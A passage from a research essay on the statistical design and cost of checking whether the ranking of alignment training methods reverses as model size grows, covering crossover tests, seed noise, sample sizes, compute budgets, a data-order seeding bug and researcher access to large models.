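The last row needs correct answers both to score the methods and to train the student that sets the ceiling for PGR. Agrawal and colleagues note that such answers may be fundamentally unavailable for tasks beyond human ability. They instead train supervisors on easy questions and students on hard ones whose answers people know. Some tasks avoid the problem, since a program can check a formal proof and researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Neither method can establish whether a model gave honest advice on a question nobody can check. A later, stronger model could supply the missing labels, but only if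 researchers already had reason to trust it on that question.

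## Statistical design for detecting a rank reversal

Every score in a crossed design contains some chance variation, so two methods can swap places or keep their order by luck. For methods A and B at scale s, the quantity to estimate is

D(s) = A's expected score − B's expected score

"Expected" means averaged over everything that could have turned out differently, such as the training seed and the choice of test questions. A rank reversal requires D to be positive at one scale and negative at another, and the data have to establish each sign separately.

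### Why a significant change is not yet a reversal

If method A beats method B significantly on the small model but not on the large one, that does not show that the ranking changed. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same inference about groups of cancer patients. A non-significant result in one group does not show that two treatments are equally good there, and significance in only one group does not show that the effect differs between groups.

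It is better to test for a change in D, which statisticians call an interaction between method and scale. But a significant interaction does not establish a reversal either. If A's lead shrinks from 8 points to 2, and each lead has a standard error of 1, the 6-point change is more than four times its own standard error. A still leads at both scales.

An interaction can also be significant when the sign of the difference is uncertain at both scales. Suppose A leads by 1.6 points on the small model and trails by 1.6 on the large one, again with standard errors of 1. The change of 3.2 points is 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02), but each difference is 1.6 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.645 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level.

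### The Gail–Simon test

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a drug may help some patients and harm others. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for this kind of crossover, which they call a qualitative interaction. Applied to two alignment methods, it works as follows:

1. At each scale, divide D by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up these squares over the scales where A leads, and separately over the scales where B leads.
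3. Take the smaller of the two sums. If it exceeds a critical value, conclude that the order reverses.

Because the test uses the smaller sum, even overwhelming evidence for A at one scale cannot make up for weak evidence for B at another. At the 5% level, the formula in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* gives critical values of 2.71 for two scales, 4.23 for three and 5.43 for four. Since 2.71 is 1.645 squared, the two-scale test amounts to a one-sided 5% test at each scale, both of which have to pass. If B leads at only one of four scales, its lead there has to be at least 2.33 standard errors for the test to detect a reversal. These values assume known standard errors. With only a few seeds, the thresholds should come from the t distribution instead, which makes them stricter.

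Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated trials with five or ten groups of patients. In six patterns with no crossover, an ordinary interaction test was significant in 40–86% of trials, while the Gail–Simon test falsely detected a crossover in at most 3%. In six patterns with a real crossover, the Gail–Simon test detected it in only 4–76% of trials. Its detection rate was lowest when a few groups had small effects in one direction and others had larger effects in the opposite direction.

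The Gail–Simon test has low power, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that a ranking is stable. This is also a reason to concentrate runs at the smallest and largest scales when the aim is to detect a reversal, because spreading the same runs over six sizes leaves a weak test at each one.

### Showing that a ranking held

A small, noisy study will rarely find a significant reversal even if one exists, so not finding one is weak evidence that the ranking is stable. To show stability, researchers need a test that poor data are unlikely to pass. They first set a margin, the largest loss they would accept from using the small-scale winner. They then assume the loss is at least this large and test whether the data rule that out.

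An equivalence test does this in both directions, to show that two methods differ by less than the margin either way. Someone deciding whether to keep using A needs only one direction, called a non-inferiority test. Suppose A clearly led on the small model and the margin is 1.5 points. The 90% confidence interval for D on the large model, which corresponds to one-sided tests at the 5% level, could support any of these conclusions:

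| 90% interval for D on the large model | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +0.5 to +3.5 | A still leads |
| −1.0 to +0.8 | The order is unclear, but using A costs less than the margin |
| −1.3 to −0.3 | The order reversed, but by less than the margin |
| −5.0 to −2.0 | The order reversed, and using A is costly |
| −4.0 to +2.0 | Inconclusive |

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two ways of training a model to program, using a 1.5-point margin. One rewarded programs that passed a weak set of tests that accepts some wrong programs, and the other used a much larger set. With five seeds each, the model trained on the weak tests scored 0.20 points lower on new problems, and the one-sided 95% bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The result rules out a loss of 1.5 points, but it does not show that the two rewards are equally good because, as Zhang notes, the experiment could not reliably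 detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Showing that A's lead stayed constant requires a separate equivalence test on the change in D between scales. That change has a larger standard error than D at either scale, so this takes more runs than showing that A is still a good choice.

### Where the noise comes from

Changing the training seed can shift scores more than the effects researchers are studying. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) built datasets to improve a model's reasoning in Greek, then retrained one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. They estimate that the variation between seeds is roughly twice the error from the limited number of test questions.

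Their three scores also look more like the result of an occasional failed run than ordinary scatter. Most tests assume a distribution closer to a bell curve, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that breaking such assumptions makes the calculated error rates inaccurate. Researchers should decide in advance whether to count collapsed runs, since users will want to know if a method collapses one time in three.

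Drawing several answers from one trained model does not measure how much results vary across training seeds. *SHARD* (2026), an alignment paper that uses an AI judge, lacked the resources to retrain with several seeds, so it generated answers five times from the same trained model. Win rates varied by a few points, but the paper acknowledges that this does not replace retraining. A longer test does not replace additional seeds either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that 200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds.

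The base model is another source of random variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much models' vulnerability to jailbreaks varies when the training recipe stays the same. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between base models and 2.1 points between post-training seeds on the same base model. The standard error was 2.9 points with four post-training seeds on one base model and 2.4 points with two base models and one seed each, although the intervals for these two figures overlap.

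Both methods in a scaling check start from the same base model, so some of the variation between base models cancels. A particular base model may still suit one method better than the other. Most public families offer only one base model at each size, so a check within such a family cannot separate the effect of size from the quirks of a single pretraining run.

Test questions add noise because a different set of equally good questions would give different scores. Comparing two models question by question reduces this noise, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows by how much. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be significant if it treats the two scores as independent. Pairing the answers by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to 2–4 points.

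Judges make random and systematic mistakes. Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between methods, as in the study by Spangher and colleagues. If a judge is right 70% of the time, detecting a difference takes about six times as many test prompts as it would with a perfect judge. Random mistakes cannot reverse a ranking on average, but they can make a constant lead appear to shrink with scale. If the judge is right 90% of the time about small models' answers and 70% about large models' answers, a true lead of 10 points at both scales will be measured as 8 points for small models and 4 for large ones. Systematic mistakes, such as favouring one method's writing style, can reverse the ranking, so researchers should compare the judge's verdicts with human labels for each method at each scale.

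For one base model and one test, the main terms combine as

variance of estimated D ≈ 2σ²/n + q²/N

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, n is the number of seeds per method, q² is the variance of the two methods' score difference on a single question, and N is the number of questions. By Wang's rule of thumb, q² is about p(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p. At 85% accuracy on 1,319 questions, question noise alone gives a standard error of about 1 point. With σ = 2 points and one seed per method, the total standard error is 3.0 points. Doubling the number of questions lowers it only to 2.9, while adding a second seed for each method lowers it to 2.2. The formula slightly overstates the total because Wang's rule includes some of the variation between runs that σ already counts.

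A mixed-effects regression can analyse results from several methods, scales and base models together. It treats method, scale and their interaction as the effects of interest, and seeds, questions and base models as random draws. It should let the effect of each method vary across base models, or its intervals will be too narrow.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, each method needs about

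n = 2 (z_α + z_β)² (σ/Δ)²

seeds. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. If σ and Δ are both 2 points, n is 15.7, so each method needs 16 seeds, or 17 with a t-test. Halving the difference quadruples the requirement:

| Standard deviation between seeds | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 3-point difference |
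|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 points | 393 | 99 | 44 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports a measured standard deviation of about 5 points and notes that almost nobody runs the hundred seeds needed to confirm a 2-point gain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect and 40 to detect an effect half that size, but they could not run that many in either case.

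Detecting a reversal takes enough seeds to establish the ranking at both scales. Suppose method A leads method B by 2 points on the small model and trails by 2 on the large one, with σ = 2 at each size. For an 80% chance that both one-sided tests are significant, each test needs about 89% power, which takes 17 seeds per method at each scale, or 68 training runs in total. If A's lead on the small model is much larger, a few seeds are enough there, and the large model needs about 13 per method.

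Showing that A is still safe to use can take more seeds. With a 1.5-point margin and σ = 2, a non-inferiority test needs about 22 seeds per method if the true difference between the methods is zero, but about 5 if A is truly 2 points ahead.

Giving both methods the same seeds, so that they see the data in the same order, can reduce these numbers. If the correlation between paired scores is 0.5, the requirement halves. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses a suitable test, which computes the difference between two methods for each of eight shared seeds, then compares the average difference with the averages from every possible assignment of plus and minus signs to those differences. Eight seeds give 256 assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.004. With five seeds it is 0.031, so a two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level.

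Every calculation above depends on σ, which researchers seldom know well. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) warns that seed requirements based on six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for σ after six runs is 0.6 to 2.4 times the estimate. If the calculation calls for 16 seeds, the number actually needed could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 96.

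The standard deviation across seeds can also differ between methods and model sizes. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, so a test that allows unequal variances, such as Welch's t-test, is safer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) follows a common practice and measures seed noise only at its smallest size, because repeats at every size would take too much compute. That was reasonable because the gaps between designs were at least five times the largest standard deviation, but it would be risky for two methods a point or two apart.

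### What the Qwen 2.5 study could detect

Li's study shows how much these calculations matter. Because its repeated runs at 7 billion parameters were identical, the only noise anyone can calculate at that size comes from the 1,319 test questions. The table compares this with what would happen if seeds also added a standard deviation of 2 points to each method's score. It uses strict scoring and treats the two methods' answers as independent:

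| Lead at 7 billion parameters | Points | Standard errors, questions only | Standard errors, questions and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| DPO over SFT | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| SimPO over SFT | 9.4 | 6.2 | 2.9 |

SimPO's lead over DPO falls short of the threshold of 1.645 standard errors, even when seed noise is ignored. Pairing the two models' saved answers would probably raise the lead to about 2 standard errors, but would still leave out the variation between training runs. The study therefore does not establish that SimPO overtook DPO.

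The reversal between SFT and DPO is much better supported. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT leads by 5.3 points, almost nine standard errors with three seeds per method. At 7 billion parameters, DPO's lead would pass its one-sided test unless the standard deviation between seeds exceeded about 3 points. Under the flexible scoring rule, where the lead is smaller, that limit falls to about 1.7 points.

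It is hard to say whether the true value is below those limits. Both methods had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters. At 3 billion, DPO's only two runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Li reports 2.0, dividing by the number of runs instead of one less than that, which makes a large difference with two runs.

Comparing DPO with 19 variants on five seeds each gives about 20% power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point, not the 80% that Li states. With five seeds per method, 80% power requires an effect of about 2.0 standard deviations, or about 3.4 after the paper's correction for 19 comparisons.

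For a variant as noisy as DPO, these thresholds are about 4.6 and 7.7 points. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's (p = 0.013), which was not significant at the corrected significance level of 0.0026. Several variants could therefore be a few points better than DPO, even though none beat it significantly. The five seeds may also not have been independent repeats for every method, since 12 of the 20 finished training with exactly the same loss on all five.

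### Selection and unequal tuning

A change of winner is weak evidence of a reversal when the methods perform similarly. If five methods are equally good, each has a one-in-five chance of ranking first in any experiment. The winner on the small model will then lose first place on the large model 80% of the time, and the method that came last on the small model will come first 20% of the time, even though model size has no effect.

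A real lead reduces this problem only gradually. If A is truly 2 points better than B at both sizes and σ is 2 points, one run of each method at each size will show a reversal about 36% of the time. With 16 seeds per method at each size, that rate falls below 1%.

Measured regret has a related bias, because the best score on the large model is partly luck. With five equally good methods, one run each and σ = 2, the best score will exceed the small-scale winner's by about 2.3 points on average, although the true regret is zero. Researchers can avoid this bias by using some seeds to identify the best method on the large model and others to measure its lead over the small-scale winner.

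Tuning creates the same bias within each method. Suppose a method's settings make no difference and σ is 2 points. The best of 4 tuning runs will be about 2.1 points above the method's true average, and the best of 16 will be about 3.5 above it. A method tuned with 16 runs will therefore appear about 1.5 points better than an equally good method tuned with 4. To prevent this, researchers should give every method the same number of tuning runs at each scale and rerun the chosen settings with new seeds before comparing methods.

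A method with four sensitive settings is harder to tune than a method with one, so giving each the same number of trials does not make tuning perfectly fair. Reporting how each method's best validation score rose with the number of trials helps show whether it was still improving when its trials ran out. If it was, its place in the ranking is provisional. If researchers can't retune the large model, they should set a rule in advance for carrying settings over from the small one. The experiment then tests each method together with that rule.

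Ideally, researchers would repeat the whole process, including tuning, for every seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) reports an approximation that used 1/51 of the compute. Varying more sources of randomness in each run, such as the data sample as well as the initial weights, brought its estimate closer to the ideal one.

### Several methods and many possible analyses

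Five methods form ten pairs, so a reversal could appear by chance in any of ten comparisons. How much correction this needs depends on the claim. Claiming that one method, A, still beats every other method on the large model requires all four tests to be significant, so none needs correcting. Claiming that at least one method overtook A requires only one significant result, so the tests need correcting. Holm's method is a standard correction. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

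Correcting for all ten pairs raises the required number of seeds per method from 16 to as many as 27 when σ and Δ are equal. Naming one or two important pairs in advance requires far fewer seeds.

Choices about the analysis also multiply the number of tests, though less visibly. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang found that training on the weak tests gave worse results on one group of new problems in all five seeds. Zhang then repeated the analysis with 106 reasonable definitions of that group. After correction for this choice, the p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.39. These are still too low, because the correction ignored other choices, such as which checkpoint to analyse. A scaling check involves similar choices of benchmark, scoring rule, model sizes and treatment of failed runs.

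### Intervals for tau

A bootstrap can show how uncertain Kendall's tau is. Each repeat draws seeds with replacement for each method at each scale and draws test questions with replacement, using the same questions for every method. It then recomputes both rankings and tau. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the tau values form an approximate confidence interval. With fewer than about ten seeds per method, this interval will usually be too narrow, and with one seed it includes no training noise.

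Noise also pulls tau towards zero, so a tau of 0.6 between two scales does not by itself mean that the ranking changed. A useful comparison is tau between two independent sets of seeds at the same scale. If that is also about 0.6, noise alone could explain the disagreement between scales.

With few methods, an extreme tau can arise by chance. In the Qwen 2.5 study, tau for the five offline methods was −0.8 under strict scoring and −0.2 under flexible scoring. If the methods' order at 7 billion parameters were random, tau would be −0.8 or lower about 4% of the time and −0.2 or lower 41% of the time.

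### Estimating where two methods cross

With results at several model sizes, researchers can fit a curve to D, A's lead over B, and estimate the size at which it reaches zero. Suppose the lead is 3, 2, 0 and −1 points at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each with a standard error of 1 point. A straight line fitted to these leads against the logarithm of size falls by 1.4 points with each doubling and crosses zero at 4.6 billion parameters.

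The crossing point is a ratio of two estimates. Fieller's method, which Boos and colleagues use for another ratio, gives a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14 billion parameters for it. A's lead is significant below this interval, and B's is significant only above it. The slope is more than three standard errors from zero, so the interaction is clear. But the largest model tested has fewer than 14 billion parameters, so the experiment does not establish that B had overtaken A at any size it included.

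This interval also assumes that the straight-line model is correct. A ranking that changes abruptly, as the Qwen 2.5 ranking did between 3 and 7 billion parameters, would produce a misleading crossing point.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of how accurately fitted curves predict results at larger scales. It trained more than 1,000 language models and more than 1,000 vision-language models, then tested several ways of choosing small runs and predicting results at 20 times the compute. No combination of data collection and fitting method predicted loss best for both kinds of model.

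A flexible five-parameter formula generally predicted loss better than a simple power law, but it did not predict the best model size better. Different sets of parameters can fit the same losses almost equally well and imply different best sizes. The same problem affects estimates of where two methods cross, as the fits by Lourie and colleagues showed. ScAn-Bench used language models with at most about 1 billion parameters and scored predictions only on pretraining loss, so alignment scores may well be harder to predict.

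König and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite cases in which such predictions failed once the data or training settings changed. Alignment methods change the training procedure, so they more closely resemble the cases where prediction failed. A fitted crossing point is most useful for choosing the model size to test next.

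### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results. Zhang fixed the test problems, the margin, the number of seeds and the length of training before the main runs, and registered replications in two other model families before collecting their data. The bound on the loss from the weak tests stayed below the 1.5-point margin in all three families. Zhang also labelled every result as planned or exploratory, so readers can tell which ones Zhang might have found by searching through the data.

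Preregistration does not guarantee a good design. One of Zhang's quality checks failed in a way that could have been predicted from the numbers in the registered document. Zhang then required every future check to have a published calculation beforehand showing at least an 80% chance of passing if the instrument worked. Likewise, before training starts, the plan for a scaling check should show at least an 80% chance of detecting a reversal large enough to matter.

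### A protocol for a scaling check

1. Name the methods, the scales and one main claim, such as "the small-scale winner still beats every rival at 7 billion parameters". Include the untreated model.
2. Choose the benchmark, the scoring rule and the margin in points. Check a sample of the scoring by hand for each method at each scale.
3. Run a pilot with several seeds at the smallest and largest scales. Confirm that different seeds produce different losses, and estimate the standard deviation for each method.
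4. Calculate the seeds needed, using a standard deviation towards the upper end of its interval. If the total is too high, drop methods or intermediate sizes before cutting seeds.
5. Register the plan, including the treatment of failed runs, the correction for multiple tests and the number of seeds at which training will stop. Adding seeds until a result becomes significant produces false reversals.
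6. Tune every method at every scale with the same number of trials, using questions that are not in the final test.
7. Rerun the chosen settings with new seeds. Give all methods the same seeds and the same test questions.
8. Calculate D and its 90% interval for each planned pair at each scale, treating the seed as the unit of repetition.
9. Report a reversal only if D is significantly positive at one scale and significantly negative at another. With more than two scales, use the Gail–Simon critical values, and correct for the number of pairs if any reversal would count.
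10. Report that the small-scale winner is safe to use only if the interval for D on the large model lies above minus the margin for every rival. If neither this nor a reversal holds, report the result as inconclusive.
11. Publish the score of every run, along with regret, tau with its bootstrap interval, and tau between two sets of seeds at the same scale.
12. Repeat the main comparison in a second model family. If a fitted curve predicts a crossing, test the methods at a size beyond it.

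## What scaling checks cost and the infrastructure they need

Comparing two offline methods at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with 17 seeds per method at each size, would cost about $900. In Li's study, an offline run took about 0.3 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 5.8 at the larger, and testing each model took about a quarter of an hour. The 68 runs would need about 225 hours on H100 GPUs, which cost $3.99 an hour in November 2026 according to Together AI's *Pricing*. Checks that involve reinforcement learning can cost hundreds or thousands of times as much.

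### What published studies spent

Li's whole study used about 235 GPU-hours, or roughly $705 at $3 an hour. The largest items were:

| | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing all the models | about 232 | 60 |
| Offline methods, 7 billion parameters | 10 | 58 |
| Online methods, 0.5 billion | 9 | 54 |
| DPO and its variants, 1.5 billion | 100 | 30 |

An online run on the smallest model took as much GPU time as an offline run on the largest, because the model keeps generating new answers during online training. The ten runs at 7 billion parameters took 58 hours and covered five methods, each trained twice. A seeding fault made the repeats identical, so about half of that time produced no new information.

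Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000, including computing, on 800 hours of work by AI agents. Retesting several of the agents' best methods on a larger model would have added little. If each training run took two GPU-hours on their 4-billion-parameter student and training time grew in proportion to model size, five methods with five seeds each would take 400 GPU-hours on a 32-billion-parameter student, or about $1,600. Methods that train the student several times would cost more.

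Reinforcement learning studies are far more expensive. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which would cost $500,000 to $720,000 at Together AI's rates. Sampling fewer answers per problem gave faster gains at first, but the gains levelled off sooner, so short runs would have favoured the wrong setting. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GB200 GPU-hours, which would cost $3.2 million to $3.7 million at the rates for the similar B200.

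### How cost grows with model size

The 6 in the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, comes from counting operations. For each token, the forward pass takes about two per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes about four. Post-training experiments usually give every model the same data, so compute grows in proportion to size. One run at each of four sizes divides the total like this:

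| Parameters | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% |
| 7 billion | 8.9% |
| 70 billion | 88.6% |

If the data grew with the model, as it often does in pretraining, the largest model would take 99%.

Real runs can take much longer than the formula implies. Li's SFT runs at 7 billion parameters took 330 minutes each. They should have taken about 20 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, even if all 7,473 training problems had filled the 512-token limit in all three passes. Inefficient software probably accounts for most of the difference, so timing one run at the largest size is worthwhile before setting a budget.

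Small runs are cheap enough that researchers can use many seeds there and take only a few finalists to the largest size. Here is a plan for eight methods, where one unit is the cost of a single run on a 1-billion-parameter model:

| Parameters | Methods | Seeds per method | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 16 | 192 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 4 | 224 |
| 70 billion | 3 | 5 | 1,050 |

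The total is 1,530 units, about 15% of what running every method at every size with 16 seeds would require. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, five seeds per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.5 points at the largest size. Running two finalists there with eight seeds each would use about the same number of units and lower the detectable difference to 2.8 points. The untreated model needs only testing, so it can stay in the comparison at every size.

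Khatri and colleagues also worked in stages. They screened design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the combined recipe's components in runs of 16,000, and then trained the full recipe for 100,000. They trained no other recipe for that long, so the stage that used the most compute tested their forecast but did not compare methods.

### What pruning can miss

Pruning fails when the eventual winner does badly on small models. If Li had kept only the three offline methods that did best at 1.5 billion parameters, SFT, IPO and KTO would have gone on to the test at 7 billion. SimPO and DPO, the two highest scorers at 7 billion under strict scoring, would have been dropped. IPO, the best of the three remaining methods at 7 billion, scored 4.5 points below SimPO under strict scoring and 1.9 points below DPO under flexible scoring. Pruning on small students would also have eliminated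 the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which did best at the widest capability gap.

Keeping all eight methods up to 7 billion parameters, as in the plan above, reduces this risk. Researchers can also test one rejected method at the largest size, choosing it at random or because they have some reason to expect it to improve with scale. Running two seeds of that method would add 9% to the plan's cost and could reveal a large reversal. Even so, a pruned check measures regret only among the methods tested at the largest size, and it cannot give a Kendall's tau for all eight.

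### Models, code and hosted training

A scaling check needs a model family with many sizes. Together AI offers fine-tuning for eight Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters. The models up to 27 billion parameters use all their parameters for every token, but the largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion per token. If the ranking of methods reverses between the 27-billion and 397-billion models, the cause could be this difference in design rather than scale.

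Fewer model families have more than one base model at each size. PolyPythia retrains Pythia models at several sizes with different seeds, and some of its runs vary only the initial weights or only the data order. One of three 410-million-parameter runs trained abnormally and behaved quite differently from the others, according to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

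Shared training code helps keep a comparison fair. In oxRL, each method has its own loss function but uses the same code for loading models and data. However, a single fault in shared code can affect every method, as the seeding fault did.

LoRA makes larger models cheaper to fine-tune mainly by saving memory. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. LoRA can store the frozen weights in 2 bytes each, or about 140 gigabytes for the same model, plus a small amount for the added matrices. To separate LoRA's effect from the effect of model size, researchers should use LoRA at every size or run both LoRA and full fine-tuning at one of the larger sizes.

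Li says full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters was infeasible on the available hardware. It needs about 120 gigabytes of memory, more than one H100 holds, but Li lists eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. If each run used two GPUs for as long as the LoRA runs used one, this missing control would have cost about $700 for five methods with three seeds, about as much as the original study.

Hosted services let researchers train large models without managing GPUs. The table gives prices per million training tokens in November 2026, from Together AI and from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers a LoRA training service called Tinker:

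| Model | Together AI, SFT | Together AI, DPO | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | $0.34 | $0.84 | – |
| Qwen3.5 4B | $0.34 | $0.84 | $0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $0.34 | $0.84 | $1.46 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | $1.05 | $2.62 | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | $5.60 | $14.00 | $6.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | – | – | $32.00 |

Together AI charges the same to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters as one with 9 billion, with a minimum of $4 per job, so very small models extend the range of sizes there but do not save money. Its price list covers only SFT and DPO, whereas Tinker users write their own training loops. On Tinker, training eight methods at 9 billion parameters (16 seeds each) and then three finalists at 397 billion (five seeds each) would cost about $2,900, excluding testing, if each run used 10 million tokens.

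Renting GPUs can be cheaper than using Tinker for small models. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated $0.09 per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented A100, compared with Tinker's $0.40 at the time. Huynh works for a company that rents out GPUs. The estimate assumes the GPU stays busy, and according to Huynh, Tinker is usually cheaper when a rented GPU would be in use less than 40–50% of the time.

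Hosted services also change their models and prices. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* lists 20 models that Tinker retired on June 12, 2026, including Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The suggested replacement for the 1-billion-parameter Llama is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen, so switching to it during a scaling check would change both model size and family. In July, Tinker raised its training prices by about 10% and its text-generation prices by about 50%, according to Huynh, so online methods became relatively more expensive.

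### How different seeds produced identical runs

PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has a component called DistributedSampler that sets the order in which a model sees its data. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shows that it shuffles the data using a random number generator with this seed:

shuffle seed = sampler seed + epoch

The sampler seed is 0 unless the programmer supplies another number. Li's software accepted a training seed but did not pass it to the sampler, so runs labelled with seeds 42, 123 and 456 all used the data in the same order.

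Full fine-tuning starts from fixed pretrained weights, so data order was the main remaining source of randomness. Data order was also fixed, so the runs made exactly the same updates. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds. The standard deviation was zero because the same run was repeated three times, so it isn't evidence of reliability.

The shared order also happened to raise some methods' scores. After Li fixed the fault and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models, DPO's three scores ranged from 48.2% to 49.6% and SimPO's from 36.9% to 41.1%. All six were below their method's original score, which had overstated the average by 2 points for DPO and almost 5 for SimPO.

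Some doubts remain about the larger models. At 3 billion parameters, Li's scores for seed 42 after the fix exactly match the original ones, 16.45% for DPO and 6.90% for SimPO, so they may come from the old runs. At 7 billion, LoRA normally fills one of its two added matrices with random numbers, which should have added another source of variation. The repeats were still identical, which suggests that the seed did not reach that step either. Passing the seed to the sampler might not have been enough to fix the problem at that size.

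*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, had a similar fault. It used the same data order for all three seeds, and it warns that this affects its reported standard deviations.

Fixing the data order across runs is less of a problem in pretraining, where the initial weights also vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Fixing the data order would therefore have hidden little of the variation, though estimates from five models are rough.

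PyTorch's formula can cause two other problems. Every pass uses the same order if the training program does not update the sampler's epoch number. The formula also adds the seed to the epoch number, so neighbouring seeds share orders. For example, the second pass with seed 0 uses the same order as the first pass with seed 1. Using seeds that are far apart avoids this overlap.

Researchers can catch all of these faults by recording the order of the examples in each pass and the starting values of any LoRA matrices, then checking that they differ between seeds. Running one seed twice then shows whether the rest of training is repeatable.

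### Who can test the largest models

For closed frontier models, access is a bigger obstacle than cost. Wen and colleagues relied on Anthropic's production training system, and Chen and colleagues on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Outside researchers usually have neither. They also lack the developer's smaller models trained on similar data, which they would need to separate the effect of model size from that of model family. Prompt-based defences are easier to check, since anyone who can send requests to a model can test a filter or a system prompt on it.

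A Schmidt Sciences call for proposals, as reproduced by the grants site Granted AI, likewise says that leading AI labs do most of the safety research on the largest models.

Outside researchers can get grants to work on large open models. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits and invited work on whether small runs can predict safety-relevant properties at larger scales. On Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, a 10-million-token training run costs $320. Testing the trained model on 1,319 questions would add about $165 if the answers averaged 5,000 tokens. A full grant would pay for about 100 runs with testing, enough to compare six methods with 16 seeds each.

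Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes smaller amounts for teaching. Each student in a class that uses the service gets $250 in credits, enough for 17 such training runs on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. The safety organisation FAR.AI also funds academics and independent researchers, but only people nominated by established experts can apply, according to its undated *Grantmaking* page.

At these prices, it is hard to justify ranking offline methods at a single small size. Adding a second size costs hundreds of dollars, and the best few methods can then be tested on models with hundreds of billions of parameters for about a thousand dollars more. Routine checks are harder to justify for online reinforcement learning, where a ranking can depend on how long training runs and a single long run can cost more than a whole offline study.

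The objection that researchers still cannot test the most informative sizes is strongest for closed models and for failures that appear only in them. Grants for open models do not solve this problem. Developers could help without releasing weights by publishing how their candidate methods ranked at each size they tested internally, how many seeds they ran, and how much they tuned each method.
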